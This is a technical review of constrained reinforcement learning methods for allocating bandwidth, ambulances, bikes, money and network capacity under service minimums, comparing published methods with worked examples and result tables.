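All of these methods need new data for every update. One update on Bottleneck used 25,000 steps. A service with 400 requests a day would take about two months to collect that much data, so it has to train in a simulator or reuse old data. *Fused Constrained Policy Reuse Optimization for Wireless Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes a method that reuses earlier policies and stored data. Its baselines include CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it describes both as dependent on fresh data.

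An existing policy can also guide learning. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies* (2020) adds a step to PCPO that moves each new policy closer to a baseline policy before the projection. On Bottleneck, the baseline was an agent already trained with PCPO. The new agent earned more reward than PCPO and met the constraint sooner. This is unsurprising because the new agent also benefited from the data used to train the baseline. The idea may be more useful to an operator who already has a working dispatch rule, and the paper suggests rule-based baselines as future work.

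### Dividing bandwidth among three groups

In the base station that Liu and colleagues simulated, each group of users (video, voice and low latency) has its own ceiling on unmet demand, whereas traffic lights have one limit for everyone. Their agent, CLARA, divides 100 megabits per second among the groups to maximize total throughput. At the start of each second, it receives the number of users in each group, but not how much data they will request.

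CLARA enforces these average limits with a logarithmic barrier instead of a projection or a learned multiplier. The barrier is the penalty described earlier, which grows as the slack shrinks. For each of the $m$ groups, it adds $\tfrac1\tau\log z_i$ to the objective, where $z_i$ is the group's slack. Liu and colleagues prove that the barrier lowers the best achievable objective by at most $m/\tau$. A large $\tau$ therefore loses less throughput but makes training fluctuate near the limit, so CLARA starts with a small $\tau$ and increases it whenever the policy settles.

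The barrier's logarithm is undefined without slack, so training with it must start from a policy that already meets every ceiling. CLARA finds one in a preliminary phase. It lowers the first group's cost until that group meets its ceiling, adds the group's barrier, and moves on to the next group. CLARA can therefore start with a service below its floor, but the agent doesn't optimize throughput until every group has met its ceiling.

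Two extra layers handle the limits that apply at every step. For delay, CLARA uses a learned safety layer like the one Dalal and colleagues developed. For total bandwidth, it uses the softmax function, which turns any three numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Liu and colleagues call this a projection as well, but it doesn't find the nearest allowed point. For example, it would change the valid split (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) to about (0.46, 0.30, 0.24). Softmax also doesn't guarantee any group a minimum share.

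They compared CLARA with four fixed rules and four learning methods. IPO is an earlier version of the barrier method in which $\tau$ is constant. The table shows the average allocations under each rule or method, converted to megabits per second.

| Method | Video | Voice | Low latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| By number of users | 49.4 | 48.7 | 1.9 |
| By number of packets | 90.7 | 9.2 | 0.2 |
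| By demand | 2.3 | 0.1 | 97.6 |
| PPO | 21.6 | 11.7 | 66.7 |
| PPO with safety layer | 19.1 | 7.5 | 73.4 |
| IPO | 25.0 | 8.7 | 66.3 |
| CLARA without safety layer | 21.6 | 5.2 | 73.2 |
| CLARA | 26.5 | 7.2 | 66.3 |
| *Average demand* | *6.8* | *0.2* | *288.4* |

PPO, with or without the safety layer, achieved slightly higher throughput than CLARA but clearly exceeded the ceilings on unmet demand. IPO exceeded them too. CLARA met the ceiling when Liu and colleagues constrained one group at a time. When they constrained video and voice together, CLARA met both ceilings and matched the best throughput. CLARA and PPO with the safety layer also kept to the delay limits better than the other methods.

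Judging by the averages in the table, CLARA still seems to have wasted bandwidth. A group can't use more than it demands, so at these averages the station could deliver at most about 73 of its 100 megabits. Voice users received about 39 times their average demand. Even if the voice group had its maximum of 100 users, they would request only about 0.4 megabits per second. The delay limits may require some spare capacity, but probably not this much. This estimate is rough because demand depends on how each method treats its users.

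Liu and colleagues didn't test CPO, PCPO or a Lagrangian method. They consider Lagrangian relaxation less efficient than IPO, but their experiments can't confirm this for the base station.

### When dissatisfied users leave

In this simulation, poor service makes users leave, so a floor measured as a share of requests can be misleading. If a group receives a share $r$ of the bandwidth it requests, each user leaves early with probability $1-r$, and the simulation multiplies the rate of new arrivals by $0.99+0.01r$.

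For example, suppose 5 users arrive each second and would stay for 20 seconds on average if they were satisfied. With enough bandwidth, the group would have 100 users, but it receives enough for only 50. Each second, 2.5 of the 50 users finish and 5 new ones arrive, so 52.5 users request service. The station meets 50/52.5 of the demand, or 95.2%, and another 2.5 users leave because of poor service. The group meets a 90% floor, although it has only half the users it would have with enough bandwidth.

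After 500 seconds, arrivals have fallen from 5 to about 4.1 per second, and measured coverage has risen further, to 96.9%. The station still serves 50 users at a time, so the improvement comes entirely from people who have stopped requesting service.

An agent rewarded for throughput has some reason to keep its users, because losing them reduces traffic when there is spare capacity. An agent rewarded for saving effort has an incentive to lose users, because it does less work when they give up and the ratio rises as if service had improved. Instead of setting the floor per resident, an operator can prevent this by counting users who left because of poor service as unserved for as long as they would have stayed. In the example, this would put coverage near 50%.

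This effect was strong in the low-latency group, which started with about 10 users but averaged only 1.9 during the simulation. Each user requested about 150 megabits per second, more than the station's whole capacity, so no policy could have fully satisfied even one of them. The rule that divides bandwidth in proportion to demand gave every group about a third of what it requested. Liu and colleagues report that this rule eventually lost all its users in the test where low-latency demand exceeded capacity, while CLARA kept more users by favoring video and voice.

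### A running record of past violations

An agent can also use its record so far to decide how much service to provide now. In *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to save electricity by putting a base station's four radio units to sleep. Each unit can stay active or enter one of four sleep modes, which last from 71 microseconds to 1 second. The agent must keep average packet drops within a limit for users with deadlines, and keep average throughput at or above a minimum for users who need a constant rate.

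The agent keeps its record in a reward machine, which here is a counter from 0 to $L$ for each constraint. The counter changes by $L\rho$, rounded to a whole number, and stays within its range, where $\rho$ is the current violation (negative when there is slack). The agent's reward is the share of energy saved minus each counter divided by $L$. With $L=100$, a violation of 4 percentage points raises the counter by 4, which lowers the reward by 0.04 at every step until later slack brings the counter down.

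The counter lets a deterministic policy meet an average floor exactly. An agent without memory may have to accept each request with probability 0.9, but an agent with a counter can accept nine requests and decline the tenth. This could make its decisions easier to justify than random ones.

Levina and colleagues compared agents using $L=100$ and $L=10$ with agents using two memoryless rewards, one that subtracts the current violations and one that weights them by Lagrange multipliers. They trained each agent for 5,000 episodes of 30 steps. The agent with $L=100$ saved the most energy while staying close to the limits. It also changed sleep modes more often than the others and adapted more to conditions. The agent with $L=10$ was more cautious than even the Lagrangian one.

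Levina and colleagues attribute this to the amount of memory, because a longer record lets the agent use a "violation budget" in difficult conditions and compensate later. Rounding may be another reason. With $L=10$, a violation or slack below 5 percentage points doesn't change the counter. If the permitted drop rate is under 5%, the slack can never reach 5 points, because the drop rate can't go below zero. The counter then never comes down, and the agent is penalized for each recorded violation until the end of the episode. The discount factor of 0.2 also makes long-term budgeting unlikely. All later steps together count only a quarter as much as the current one, so the agent probably reacts to the counter more than it plans ahead.

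Two details make the method risky for a firm floor. The formal constraints apply to each user, but the counters track averages over each group, which can hide very poor service to one user. The counter is also defined so that it can't fall once it reaches its highest state, so unless the program ends the episode at that point, the agent has nothing to gain from restoring service.

A violation budget suits a floor on average service, but not a service such as ambulances, because extra coverage tomorrow doesn't help someone who needs an ambulance today.

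### A fixed penalty with an accurate model

In *QPLEX Decision Processes*, Dieker, Hackman and colleagues (2026) kept a service near its limit without a projection or a learned multiplier. They simulated a station with 20 servers and 5 waiting places over 50 periods. The agent sets a price each period, and higher prices attract fewer customers. It maximizes revenue, but the probability that anyone is waiting must not exceed 0.05 in any period.

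They subtracted a penalty of 100 times the amount by which this probability exceeds 0.05. Like the penalty that Sengupta and colleagues proposed for their warehouse, this one doesn't reward staying further below the limit, so the best policy can be almost exactly at the limit. The penalty also can't be split into a reward for each customer, so Dieker and colleagues used a model that calculates the approximate probability of each number of customers in every period. Its gradients therefore contain no sampling noise.

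In 10 million simulated runs of the resulting policy, the highest probability of waiting was 0.0523, which exceeded the limit by 0.0023. Average revenue was 48.6. Dieker and colleagues also tried 1,296 simpler policies, whose prices depended only on how busy the station was. The best of these that met the limit earned 37.7.

The limit applies to waiting, however, not to the number of people served. The highest price turns everyone away, which leaves no one waiting. The trained policy charged its highest prices just before the periods when the limit was hardest to meet. A public service with a similar limit on waiting would therefore need a separate floor on the number of people it admits.

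The method also depends on an accurate model of service times. In the simulation, each customer took between 11 and 20 periods to serve. Dieker and colleagues trained a second policy on a common simplification with the same average service time, in which a customer has the same chance of finishing in every period. In this model, some customers finish almost immediately. The model predicted that the policy would meet the limit and earn 54.8. With the correct service times, the predicted revenue was 48.8, and the probability of waiting far exceeded 0.05 in many periods.

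## Simulated allocation tasks with a minimum for every place

A minimum number of ambulances at every station must hold at each step, not just on average as in the previous simulations, and a safety layer can enforce it exactly. An operator can still run simulations to measure how well the agent uses the ambulances beyond those minimums, and how much computing the layer needs when a city has dozens of stations.

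### Ambulances and bikes

In *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar (2018) simulated two services. In the first, an agent distributes 32 ambulances among 25 stations in a 14 km by 7 km city and revises the plan every 30 minutes. It earns one point for each emergency that an ambulance reaches within 10 minutes. An ambulance can't take calls while it drives to a new station, so frequent changes reduce service.

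In the second task, an agent distributes 760 bikes among the 95 stations of Boston's Hubway system during the morning peak, and loses one point for each customer who finds no bike. Demand comes from slightly modified records of 60 weekdays, 20 for training and 40 for testing. Each station has a minimum and maximum number of bikes, and the method also allows limits for whole regions.

There are about 4 quadrillion ways to place 32 identical ambulances at 25 stations, far too many for an agent to compare. The agent therefore proposes a fraction of the fleet for each station, and the program converts these fractions to the nearest allowed whole numbers of ambulances.

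Bhatia and colleagues tested three ways to keep the fractions within the limits. All three build on DDPG, which trains a deterministic policy using a critic.

In **projection with a penalty**, the program carries out the allowed split nearest the policy's output but leaves the projection out of the gradient calculation. Instead, a penalty in the training objective grows with every shortfall and excess. The method works for any linear limits, including those on overlapping regions. Its weakness is that the policy's gradient depends on the critic's estimates for forbidden splits, although the critic learns only from allowed ones.

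**Constrained softmax.** This layer grants the minimums first. Suppose three stations each have a minimum of 0.1, and their maximums are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. After each station receives 0.1, a remainder of 0.7 is left, of which the stations can take at most $u=(3/7,\,4/7,\,5/7)$. The network outputs a number $y_k$ between 0 and 1 for each of the $n$ stations, and station $k$ receives this fraction of the remainder:

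$$\frac{y_k+q_k}{\sum_i (y_i+q_i)},\qquad q_k=\frac{(n-1)\,u_k}{\sum_i u_i-1}-1 .$$

In the example, $q=(0.2,\,0.6,\,1)$. If the network gives the first station as much weight as it can, with $y$ close to $(1,0,0)$, the final split is (0.40, 0.25, 0.35), which puts that station at its maximum.

The constants $q_k$ also keep stations away from their minimums. With $y$ close to $(1,1,0)$, the third station still receives 0.28, almost three times its minimum. The first station never receives less than about 0.14, so the layer can't produce (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), although that split meets every limit. The maximums cause this problem. If the operator sets only minimums, every $q_k$ is zero and the layer can come arbitrarily close to any allowed split.

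The formula also fails if one maximum is much lower than the others, because its $q_k$ becomes negative. For example, with maximums of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the formula can give the first station a negative share. Bhatia and colleagues give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 as an example of this failure, but the formula works for those maximums.

**Clamp and redistribute.** If any output lies outside its station's limits, the layer first rescales the outputs to fit within the limits. It then adds or subtracts the same amount from every share so that they total 1. It sets any share below its minimum to that minimum and repeats the adjustment for the rest, then does the same for the maximums. For example, with the same limits, outputs of (0.1, 0.5, 0.6) total 1.2. Subtracting 0.067 from each would leave the first station at 0.033, so the layer sets it to 0.1 and subtracts 0.1 from each of the others. The result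 is (0.1, 0.4, 0.5).

When each station has its own limits, this layer finds the exact projection of the rescaled outputs, although Bhatia and colleagues call it approximate. The rescaled outputs start within the limits, so the adjustments all go in one direction and a station that reaches its minimum stays there. The layer therefore has the same action aliasing as exact projection, and Bhatia and colleagues added a penalty on the network's original outputs for this method too.

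OptLayer, the exact layer developed for robot arms, was at least ten times slower. Bhatia and colleagues couldn't finish evaluating it on their computers, but in limited tests it performed about as well as clamping.

The table gives average scores over five training runs. In the first two rows, the score is the number of emergencies reached in time per day. In the last row, it is the number of customers lost per morning, counted as negative points.

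| Task | Earlier method | Projection with penalty | Constrained softmax | Clamp and redistribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulances, predictable demand | 342.9 | 342.1 | 339.4 | 341.2 |
| Ambulances, random surges | 309.3 | 316.5 | 312.3 | 353.2 |
| Bikes | −175 | −80.6 | −59.1 | −69.3 |

The earlier method for the ambulances is a fixed plan that places vehicles one by one where each adds the most. It ignores the minimums and maximums and is close to the best possible plan when demand is predictable. The agents came within about 1% of it in that case, so the limits probably reduced performance very little. During surges, the clamping agent reached 14% more emergencies than the fixed plan, while the other two agents gained 1% to 2%. The constrained softmax may have done worse because it can't bring several stations to their maximums at once, though Bhatia and colleagues didn't test this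 explanation.

The bike result is harder to interpret because the earlier method could use only ten trailers carrying five bikes each, while the agents' reward did not penalize moving bikes. The published scores also aren't broken down by area of the city, so an operator can't tell from them whether a minimum number of ambulances at each station led to similar response times everywhere.

### Drawing only allowed splits

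PASPO, the method that Winkel and colleagues designed for constrained allocation, draws each share from the interval that is still allowed, so it never has to correct a proposal. With three districts and a minimum of 0.2 each, the first share can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, because the other two districts need 0.4 between them. If the agent draws 0.5, the second share must lie between 0.2 and 0.3. If it then draws 0.25, the third district gets the remaining 0.25.

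For each share, a neural network uses the earlier shares to set the shape of a beta distribution, which covers a bounded interval and can favor any part of it. Winkel and colleagues prove that this process always produces an allowed split and can produce any of them. Each end of an interval belongs to some allowed split, and because the allowed set is convex, so does every value in between. PASPO therefore has no action aliasing, and it can reach splits that the constrained softmax can't.

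Drawing in sequence favors the first district. If each draw is uniform over its interval, the first district in the example gets 0.4 on average and the others get 0.3 each. With seven places and no minimums, the first gets half of everything on average, and the sixth and seventh get less than 2% each. An agent that starts this way rarely tries large allocations to the later places.

PASPO corrects the bias before training by drawing random allowed splits and fitting the starting distributions to them. In tests without limits, agents lacking this correction trained more slowly and settled on a worse policy. With the correction, reversing the order of the places made no significant difference.

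Winkel and colleagues compared PASPO with six methods on three tasks:

- In the investment task, the agent divides money among 12 stocks and cash each month for a year. The five limits include minimums and maximums for groups of assets and for portfolio measures such as dividend yield.
- In the computing task, the agent divides jobs among nine servers under five random limits and earns reward for jobs finished on time.
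- In the artificial task, the agent divides a total seven ways under 611 limits, and a random neural network determines the reward.

CPO, CUP, PPO-Lagrangian and two penalty methods (IPO and P3O) violated the limits, while PASPO and OptLayer stayed within them, to a tolerance of 0.001. PASPO also reached a higher average reward than any other method on all three tasks, and reached it sooner.

The violations are weak evidence against methods meant to keep average service above a floor. CPO, CUP, PPO-Lagrangian and P3O had a ceiling of zero on total cost, and IPO had a ceiling of 0.001 because its barrier needs some slack. Their policies used a Dirichlet distribution, which gives some probability to every region of possible splits, including the forbidden ones. Such a policy can make violations rare but can't rule them out, so these methods could not have met a ceiling of zero exactly, though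 they might still have kept an average floor well.

OptLayer is the fairer comparison because it also guarantees the limits. It earned a lower reward than PASPO, which fits the theory that aliasing slows learning. However, PASPO used a separate network for each share, while the other methods used a single policy network with two small hidden layers, so part of PASPO's advantage may come from its larger network.

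PASPO's main drawback is computing time. For every share except the last, it solves two linear programs (problems of maximizing or minimizing a linear quantity under linear limits), one for each end of the interval. That makes 16 per action for nine servers and 24 for 13 assets. For 95 bike stations it would be 188, and PASPO can't solve them all at the same time because each interval depends on the earlier draws. Winkel and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and say that PASPO has difficulty when the number of places is very large.

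An operator could avoid the linear programs when the station limits are simple. The most a station can get is its own maximum or what remains minus the later stations' minimums, whichever is lower. The least it can get is its own minimum or what remains minus the later stations' maximums, whichever is higher. The linear programs are needed only for more complicated limits, such as those of overlapping regions.

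### Minimums for overlapping groups

An operator may want at least 30% of ambulances in the north and at least 50% in rural districts, with some districts in both groups. In *Simplex Decomposition for Portfolio Allocation Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Winkel, Strauß and colleagues (2024) solve this problem for two groups without linear programs. They designed their method, CAOSD, for investors with minimum holdings in two groups of assets.

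In one example, an agent divides money among five assets, with at least 30% in assets 1 and 3 combined and at least 50% in assets 2 and 4 combined. CAOSD splits the decision into three parts so that any choice the agent makes meets both minimums. The agent divides 30% of the money between assets 1 and 3, then 50% between assets 2 and 4, and finally the remaining 20% among all five.

If the groups overlap, money in a shared asset counts toward both minimums, and CAOSD reduces the second group's part accordingly. If the minimums add up to more than 100%, some money has to go to shared assets. With minimums of 70% and 60%, this is at least 30%, which the agent divides among the shared assets first. A maximum for one group is the same as a minimum for everything outside it, so the method covers maximums too.

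Winkel, Strauß and colleagues ran 100 experiments, each with a random pair of minimums for groups drawn from 12 stocks and cash. The agents trained in a simulated market based on Nasdaq-100 prices from 2010 to 2020. The table gives average annual returns in the simulation and on actual prices from 2021. RCPO is a Lagrangian method. The last row is for splits chosen at random from those allowed.

| Method | Simulated market | Actual prices, 2021 |
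|---|---|---|
| CAOSD | 32.7% | 55.2% |
| P3O | 30.5% | 52.2% |
| RCPO | 29.2% | 49.7% |
| IPO | 21.2% | 35.0% |
| Random | 20.9% | 33.3% |

CAOSD earned the most even though it guarantees that every minimum is met, which P3O, RCPO and IPO do not. In the simulated market, its 95% confidence interval is entirely above P3O's. For 2021, the intervals overlap (52.2% to 58.2% for CAOSD and 49.2% to 55.2% for P3O), although the paper calls CAOSD's advantage significant in both cases. CAOSD handles at most two limits, so an operator with a minimum for each of three overlapping regions would need PASPO or a projection.

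### Redrawing forbidden proposals

Solving an optimization problem for every action is slow, but checking whether an allocation meets its minimums takes only a few comparisons. Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) use this check in their ARAM method, described in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*. If the agent proposes a forbidden action, ARAM discards it and draws another from the same policy.

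With an untrained policy, this can take practically forever. If $n$ places have minimums $m_i$ and the policy spreads its proposals evenly over all splits, the share of proposals that meet every minimum is

$$\Big(1-\sum_i m_i\Big)^{n-1}.$$

For ten districts with a minimum of 0.05 each, only 0.2% of random proposals are allowed. If each of 25 stations needs at least one of 32 ambulances, about one in 7 quadrillion is allowed. PASPO's correction for early places has the same problem, because it finds random allowed splits by discarding forbidden ones. If minimums are the only constraints, a program can avoid the problem by granting them first and splitting only the remainder at random.

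ARAM trains the policy to propose allowed actions by penalizing each forbidden proposal and leaving the simulated situation unchanged. To avoid tuning the penalty's weight, Hung and colleagues train one policy for many weights at once and choose a weight afterwards. They prove that the best allowed policy for the original problem remains optimal when the penalty is added.

Two of the tests use small bike-sharing systems, one with 90 bikes at three stations and one with 150 bikes at five. Each station holds at most 40 bikes. In the smaller system, this maximum creates a minimum of 10 per station, because the other two stations can hold only 80 of the 90 bikes. If proposals were spread evenly over all the ways to divide the bikes, about 11% would stay within the maximum with three stations and 1.2% with five.

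The next table gives the share of allowed proposals after training. DPre+ and SPre+ project each action the policy outputs and add a penalty, and NFWPO solves a sequence of optimization problems to guide its updates. FlowPG uses a normalizing flow, a reversible neural network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one.

| Method | 3 stations | 5 stations |
|---|---|---|
| DPre+ | 25% | 13% |
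| SPre+ | 28% | 31% |
| FOCOPS with projection | 45% | 16% |
| FlowPG | 59% | 68% |
| NFWPO | 73% | 84% |
| ARAM | 72% | 77% |

At a 72% acceptance rate, ARAM needs about 1.4 draws per action on average. In most of the tests, which also included robots and a communication network, it solved 100 to 100,000 times fewer quadratic programs than the other methods. On the robot tasks it took 45 to 64 microseconds per action, compared with 67 to 303 for the others. Hung and colleagues kept a final projection during testing, so every executed action was allowed.

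FOCOPS, which was designed for limits that apply on average, did worse than ARAM even with a projection added. With three stations, its average return was −1,930, compared with −1,650 for ARAM. With five, it was −16,100, compared with −15,100. This comparison is fairer to such methods than the PASPO experiments were, because the projection enforces the limits and only the reward is compared. But five stations are far fewer than 95, so the test doesn't show whether ARAM can find allowed proposals in a large city.

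Two papers from 2025 also replace the projection. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses a normalizing flow trained to make all allowed actions equally likely and to avoid forbidden ones. Because the flow is learned, it can still produce a forbidden action, as FlowPG did in the bike tests. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* uses distributions cut off at the limits and lets the allowed actions depend on the situation, which a real fleet needs whenever a vehicle breaks down. The PASPO paper leaves such changing limits to future work.

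### Planning against sampled demand

Ghosh, Lim and colleagues (2022) returned to the 95 bike stations in *Neural-Progressive Hedging*. They trained an agent without any limits, then corrected its plan during operation using stochastic programming, which optimizes decisions over many possible futures.

Every 30 minutes, the program samples 200 scenarios of customer demand and finds the best allowed plan for each. The operator has to act before knowing which scenario will occur, so the program averages the plans. The average is also allowed, because the set of allowed plans is convex. The program then solves each scenario again with a penalty for differing from the average, and repeats this until the plans agree. In the early rounds it also mixes in the agent's proposal, but the proposal's weight falls to zero, so the final plan meets the minimum and maximum at every station.

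Over three test mornings, the method earned 11.3% more reward than the agent alone. A cautious version, which optimized for the worst 1% of scenarios, earned 7.9% more. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian trained for a million episodes but earned less and violated the station limits during the test.

The gain over the unconstrained agent must come from planning with a model of demand, not from the limits. The method assumes that the operator's decisions hardly affect demand. That assumption fails if people stop requesting a service after being turned away, as they did in the simulated mobile network. The sample of three mornings is also small.

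In a second test by Ghosh and colleagues, an investor with nine stocks had to hold enough cash each day to cover payments that accumulated over 30 days. PPO-Lagrangian learned to meet this minimum in training but fell well below it on later market data, and CPO never learned to meet it. A simple rule that always held a generous cash reserve met the minimum but earned less than the planning method.

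The PPO-Lagrangian result matters for any service whose demand changes after training, because a policy that has learned to meet a minimum can miss it under new conditions. A correction calculated from the minimum itself will still meet it, as long as the operator knows the minimum when choosing the action.

### Minimums that depend on the situation

*Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies minimums that apply only under certain conditions, such as "if region 2 receives more than 300 units, region 3 must receive at least 800". Its method, SCRL, uses a learned penalty instead of a projection, and the minimums apply to a region's total over an episode.

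The two simulated tasks are delivering medical supplies in Beijing and spraying pesticide on farmland in Saskatchewan, each with five regions. A vehicle releases supplies at a constant rate, so a region receives more the longer the vehicle stays. The reward is higher when the vehicle moves faster, which gives the agent an incentive to deliver as little as possible.

An agent can satisfy an if-then rule by meeting its requirement or by avoiding its condition. Suppose region 2 receives 400 units and region 3 receives 500. The agent can comply by delivering 300 more units to region 3 or 100 fewer to region 2. The second option is a smaller change, so a conditional floor meant to improve service in one region may instead reduce service in another.

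The allowed set is also no longer convex. Delivering (300, 0) to the two regions meets the rule, and so does (1,000, 800), but the point halfway between them, (650, 400), does not. A point outside the set may therefore have two equally near projections, and the convexity arguments behind PCPO and PASPO no longer apply.

SCRL keeps a separate penalty factor for each of the two ways to comply and raises each factor while its condition is violated, like a Lagrange multiplier. When both conditions are violated, it penalizes one at random, favoring the one with the smaller factor. If the factors are 1 and 3, it penalizes the first condition 75% of the time. The random choice keeps the agent from pursuing only the condition that looks closest to being met, which may be impossible to meet.

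Each setting has three tasks. The if-then task uses a rule like the one above. The priority task requires equal deliveries to two groups of regions if certain regions can't all receive their minimums. The joint task requires both the minimums and equal deliveries. The table gives the average violation and reward over ten runs, with DDPG as the unconstrained agent.

| Task | DDPG | RCPO | SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
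| Medical, if-then | 4.8 / −2.1 | 5.1 / −2.1 | 0.0 / −13.1 |
| Medical, priority | 30.2 / −2.7 | 33.4 / −2.1 | 0.0 / −18.5 |
| Medical, joint | 54.0 / −2.1 | 54.0 / −2.1 | 37.2 / −9.6 |
| Pesticide, if-then | 4.9 / −2.1 | 11.5 / −3.2 | 0.0 / −45.4 |
| Pesticide, priority | 10.4 / −2.1 | 1.3 / −3.2 | 0.0 / −9.5 |
| Pesticide, joint | 19.5 / −2.1 | 13.2 / −3.0 | 4.3 / −24.5 |

SCRL nearly eliminated violations on the if-then and priority tasks but not on the joint tasks, where the requirements can conflict. The priority rule is useful for a service whose fleet may become too small to meet every minimum, because it specifies in advance how to share the shortage. RCPO can't represent if-then rules and used a substitute cost instead, so its violations don't show that Lagrangian methods in general would fail.

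SCRL's compliance sometimes came with a much lower reward. On the pesticide if-then task, its reward was −45.4, compared with −13.7 for DCRL, an earlier method that Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained on only one way of complying, keeping region 2 at or below 300 units. DCRL still had an average violation of 3.5. SCRL may therefore have met the rule by delivering far more to region 3 when a small cut in region 2 would have been enough.

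## Trials on physical mobile networks

A simulator contains only the delays and demand that its designers included, so an agent that keeps service above a minimum in simulation can fall below it on real equipment. Liu, Choi and Han (2021), in *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks*, measured this gap with SafeSlicing, a system that divides a mobile network's capacity among applications. They trained a policy in a simulator based on measurements of their test network, then ran it on the network itself. In the simulator, about 90% of response times were under 0.73 seconds and the longest was 0.76 seconds. On the real network, only 62% were under 0.73 seconds and the longest was 0.83 seconds.

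The agent can adapt by continuing to learn on the real network, but its mistakes then affect live traffic. Researchers limit the harm by using small test networks and replaying recorded demand.

Mobile networks suit such trials because operators already promise minimum service by contract. An operator can split one physical network into several virtual ones, called slices, for uses such as video or remote control. A service-level agreement sets the minimum each slice must deliver, for example 30 video frames per second. The operator wants to meet that minimum with as little capacity as possible, which gives a learning agent the usual incentive to provide too little.

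### OnSlicing: a multiplier and a fallback

In *OnSlicing*, Liu, Choi and Han (2021) built a test network from 4G and 5G base stations, a switch, servers and three smartphones. Its three slices served an augmented-reality application that needed an average response time of 500 milliseconds, a video stream that needed 30 frames per second, and a remote-control application that needed 99.999% reliable radio transmission. Demand followed records from base stations in the Italian province of Trento. Each slice had its own agent, which chose the slice's bandwidth and computing power and earned more reward the less it used.

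The cost in each period is the missing share of the required performance, so 20 frames per second instead of 30 gives a cost of 0.33. The average cost over a day of 96 fifteen-minute periods must not exceed 5%. Because the limit applies to the average, a slice could fail completely for an hour every day, which is four of the 96 periods or 4.2%, and still meet it.

The agents learn with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier on the cost. For immediate protection, OnSlicing adds a fallback policy, a fixed rule that takes over when the agent is about to use up the day's allowance. The rule comes from a search for the smallest allocation that meets the requirement at each level of traffic. In every period, a neural network predicts the cost $\mu$ that the rule would add if it ran the slice for the rest of the day, along with the uncertainty $\sigma$ of that prediction. The rule takes over if

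$$\text{cost so far}+\mu+\eta\,\sigma\;\ge\;96\times0.05=4.8 ,$$

where a larger $\eta$ makes the system more cautious. Suppose the cost so far is 3.9, $\mu=0.5$, $\sigma=0.2$ and $\eta=2$. The total is 4.8, so the rule runs the slice until the end of the day. This is roughly the last moment at which the rule can still keep the day under its ceiling. The method therefore needs a rule that meets the floor by itself, as this one did in the tests.

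The agents also started by imitating the rule from recorded data, so their first decisions on the network were close to the rule's.

### How much each protection contributed

A learning agent with a fixed penalty and no fallback could have a violation rate above 30% during training. For about 20 epochs of 1,000 decisions each, it did worse than the rule on both violations and resource use. The test network compressed each 15-minute period into about 5 seconds, so 20 epochs took a little over a day. On a live network, with one decision every 15 minutes, they would take about seven months.

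The table gives averages over the whole learning phase for versions of OnSlicing, with the rule for comparison.

| Version | Resources used | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| OnSlicing | 29.1% | 0.06% |
| Fallback only after the ceiling is exceeded | 30.8% | 0.33% |
| No fallback | 29.6% | 2.94% |
| Fallback with large errors added to the prediction | 52.9% | 1.03% |
| Rule alone | 52.2% | 0% |

The fallback removed about 98% of the violations that occurred without it and used no extra resources. Poor predictions eliminated nearly all of OnSlicing's resource savings over the rule alone and also caused some violations.

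The multiplier's own contribution is harder to determine. The version without a fallback averaged 2.94%, far below the 30% that the agent with a fixed penalty could reach. But this version also started by imitating the rule, and no test separated the effect of the imitation from that of the multiplier. The 30% also appears to be a peak rather than an average.

The violation percentages are somewhat unclear. Liu, Choi and Han count a violation when the cumulative cost exceeds the ceiling. Switching to the rule after that point should be too late to prevent a violation, yet it reduced the figure from 2.94% to 0.33%. The percentages may therefore partly reflect how large the violations were.

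After training, OnSlicing used 20.2% of resources, 61.3% less than the rule-based method, with no violations. OnRL, a learning method adapted from video calls, used 23.1% and had a violation rate of 15.4%.

### When the slices ask for too much

Because each agent decides separately, their requests can add up to more than the network has. A common remedy, which the OnSlicing paper calls projection, is to scale every request down in proportion. If the agents for three slices request 50, 40 and 30 units when only 100 are available, the slices get about 42, 33 and 25. If the first slice needs 45 units to meet its service agreement, it will fall short, even if another slice could have spared some.

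In the tests, scaling reduced resource use from 20.2% to 18.2% but raised violations from zero to 3.66%. OnSlicing instead applies a penalty to each overbooked resource and raises it until the requests fit. Each agent revises its request to limit the loss of service, and the process took fewer than two rounds on average.

This result is evidence against enforcing capacity alone, but not against the projection program described earlier, which includes every district's minimum as well as the total. To use that program, an operator must know how much capacity each slice needs, which depends on traffic and radio conditions.

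In a separate test with a fixed, slower radio setting, OnSlicing had no violations on 5G but averaged 0.66% on 4G. The 4G network lacked the capacity to carry peak demand, which no fallback can fix.

### SafeSlicing: pretraining and a constraint network

SafeSlicing uses one agent for all three slices of a 4G test network. The average response time must stay within 0.6 seconds. In every period, the slices together may use at most 80% of each resource, and each slice must receive at least 6%.

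A Lagrange multiplier for each slice enforces the target for average response time. The paper's formula requires performance to be at least the target, which suits a frame rate but has to be reversed for a response time. A second neural network, the constraint network, converts each proposal into an allocation within the capacity limit. Liu, Choi and Han trained it on random proposals to keep the total under 80% while preserving as much of the variety among the proposals as possible, which reduces action aliasing.

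Proposals used between 18% and 80% of capacity with the constraint network, compared with about 20% to 260% without it. The constraint network also led to shorter response times and lower resource use than clamping or a safety layer that picks the nearest allowed action.

Training on samples does not prove that the constraint network will always respect the limits. For limits this simple, an operator could use an exact formula instead:

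$$z_i=0.06+0.62\,u_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is the share for slice $i$ and the numbers $u_i$ are at least zero and add up to at most 1. Every slice then gets its 6%, and the total can't exceed 80%.

The agent trained in the simulator for 200 episodes, each representing a day. Response times rose when it moved to the physical equipment, and it needed up to 100 more episodes there to bring them back to about 0.6 seconds. The table shows the results after this training.

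| Method | Resources used | Response time (seconds) | Capacity violations |
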